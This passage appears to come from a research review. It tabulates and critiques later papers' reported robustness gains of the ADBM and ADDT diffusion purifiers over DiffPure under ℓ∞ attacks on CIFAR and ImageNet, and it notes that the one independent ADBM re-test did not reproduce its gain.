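All three papers list results for ADBM, and Dou and colleagues also list ADDT, but most of these numbers come from the original papers. The table compares the gain over DiffPure implied by each later paper's results with the gain in the original paper. Accuracies are percentages under ℓ∞ attacks, with DiffHammer used in the first two rows and PGD+EOT in the rest.

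| Later paper | Purifier and dataset | DiffPure | Trained purifier | Gain | Original gain | New test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaert and colleagues | ADBM, CIFAR-10 | 40.64 | 32.35 | −8.3 | +5.5 | yes |
| Collaert and colleagues | ADBM, CIFAR-100 | 15.87 | 7.13 | −8.7 | none reported | yes |
| Huang and colleagues | ADBM, CIFAR-10 | 42.20 | 47.70 | +5.5 | +5.5 | no |
| Dou and colleagues | ADBM, CIFAR-10 | 42.20 | 47.70 | +5.5 | +5.5 | no |
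| Dou and colleagues | ADDT, CIFAR-10 | 42.20 | 55.76 | +13.6 | +6.8 | no |
| Dou and colleagues | ADDT, ImageNet | 30.15 | 35.83 | +5.7 | +0.5 | no |
| Dou and colleagues | ADDT, CIFAR-100 | 11.57 | 18.85 | +7.3 | +3.3 | unclear |

The one clear re-test of ADBM did not reproduce its gain. Collaert and colleagues fine-tuned the model themselves with the original code and settings, and it was less robust than DiffPure on both datasets.

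However, the comparison was somewhat unfair to ADBM. ADBM ran with five DDIM steps, while DiffPure ran with ten steps of the more random DDPM sampler, which was about 5 points more robust than DDIM in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. The attacker also used the exact gradient for ADBM but only the gradient through a shortened chain for DiffPure. In *ADBM*, both purifiers used the same sampler and number of steps.

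The two purifiers also differed in clean accuracy. With less noise, DiffPure had 91.61% clean and 35.25% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.93% and 32.35% for ADBM. The choice of sampler could explain that 3-point gap in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the gap at similar clean accuracy was still about 6 points. If the original gain held on CIFAR-10, the differences in set-up would have to account for almost 14 points at the standard noise level, which seems too much. Running DiffHammer on a diffusion model with ADBM's sampler but without its fine-tuning would show how much the fine-tuning contributes.

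There is no clear re-test of ADDT. The table shows large gains because Dou and colleagues compare ADDT's published scores with DiffPure scores that are lower than those in ADDT's own paper. On CIFAR-10, the two scores also come from different classifiers. Only the CIFAR-100 result might be new, but it can't confirm the gain because there is no matching score for the same diffusion model without ADDT.
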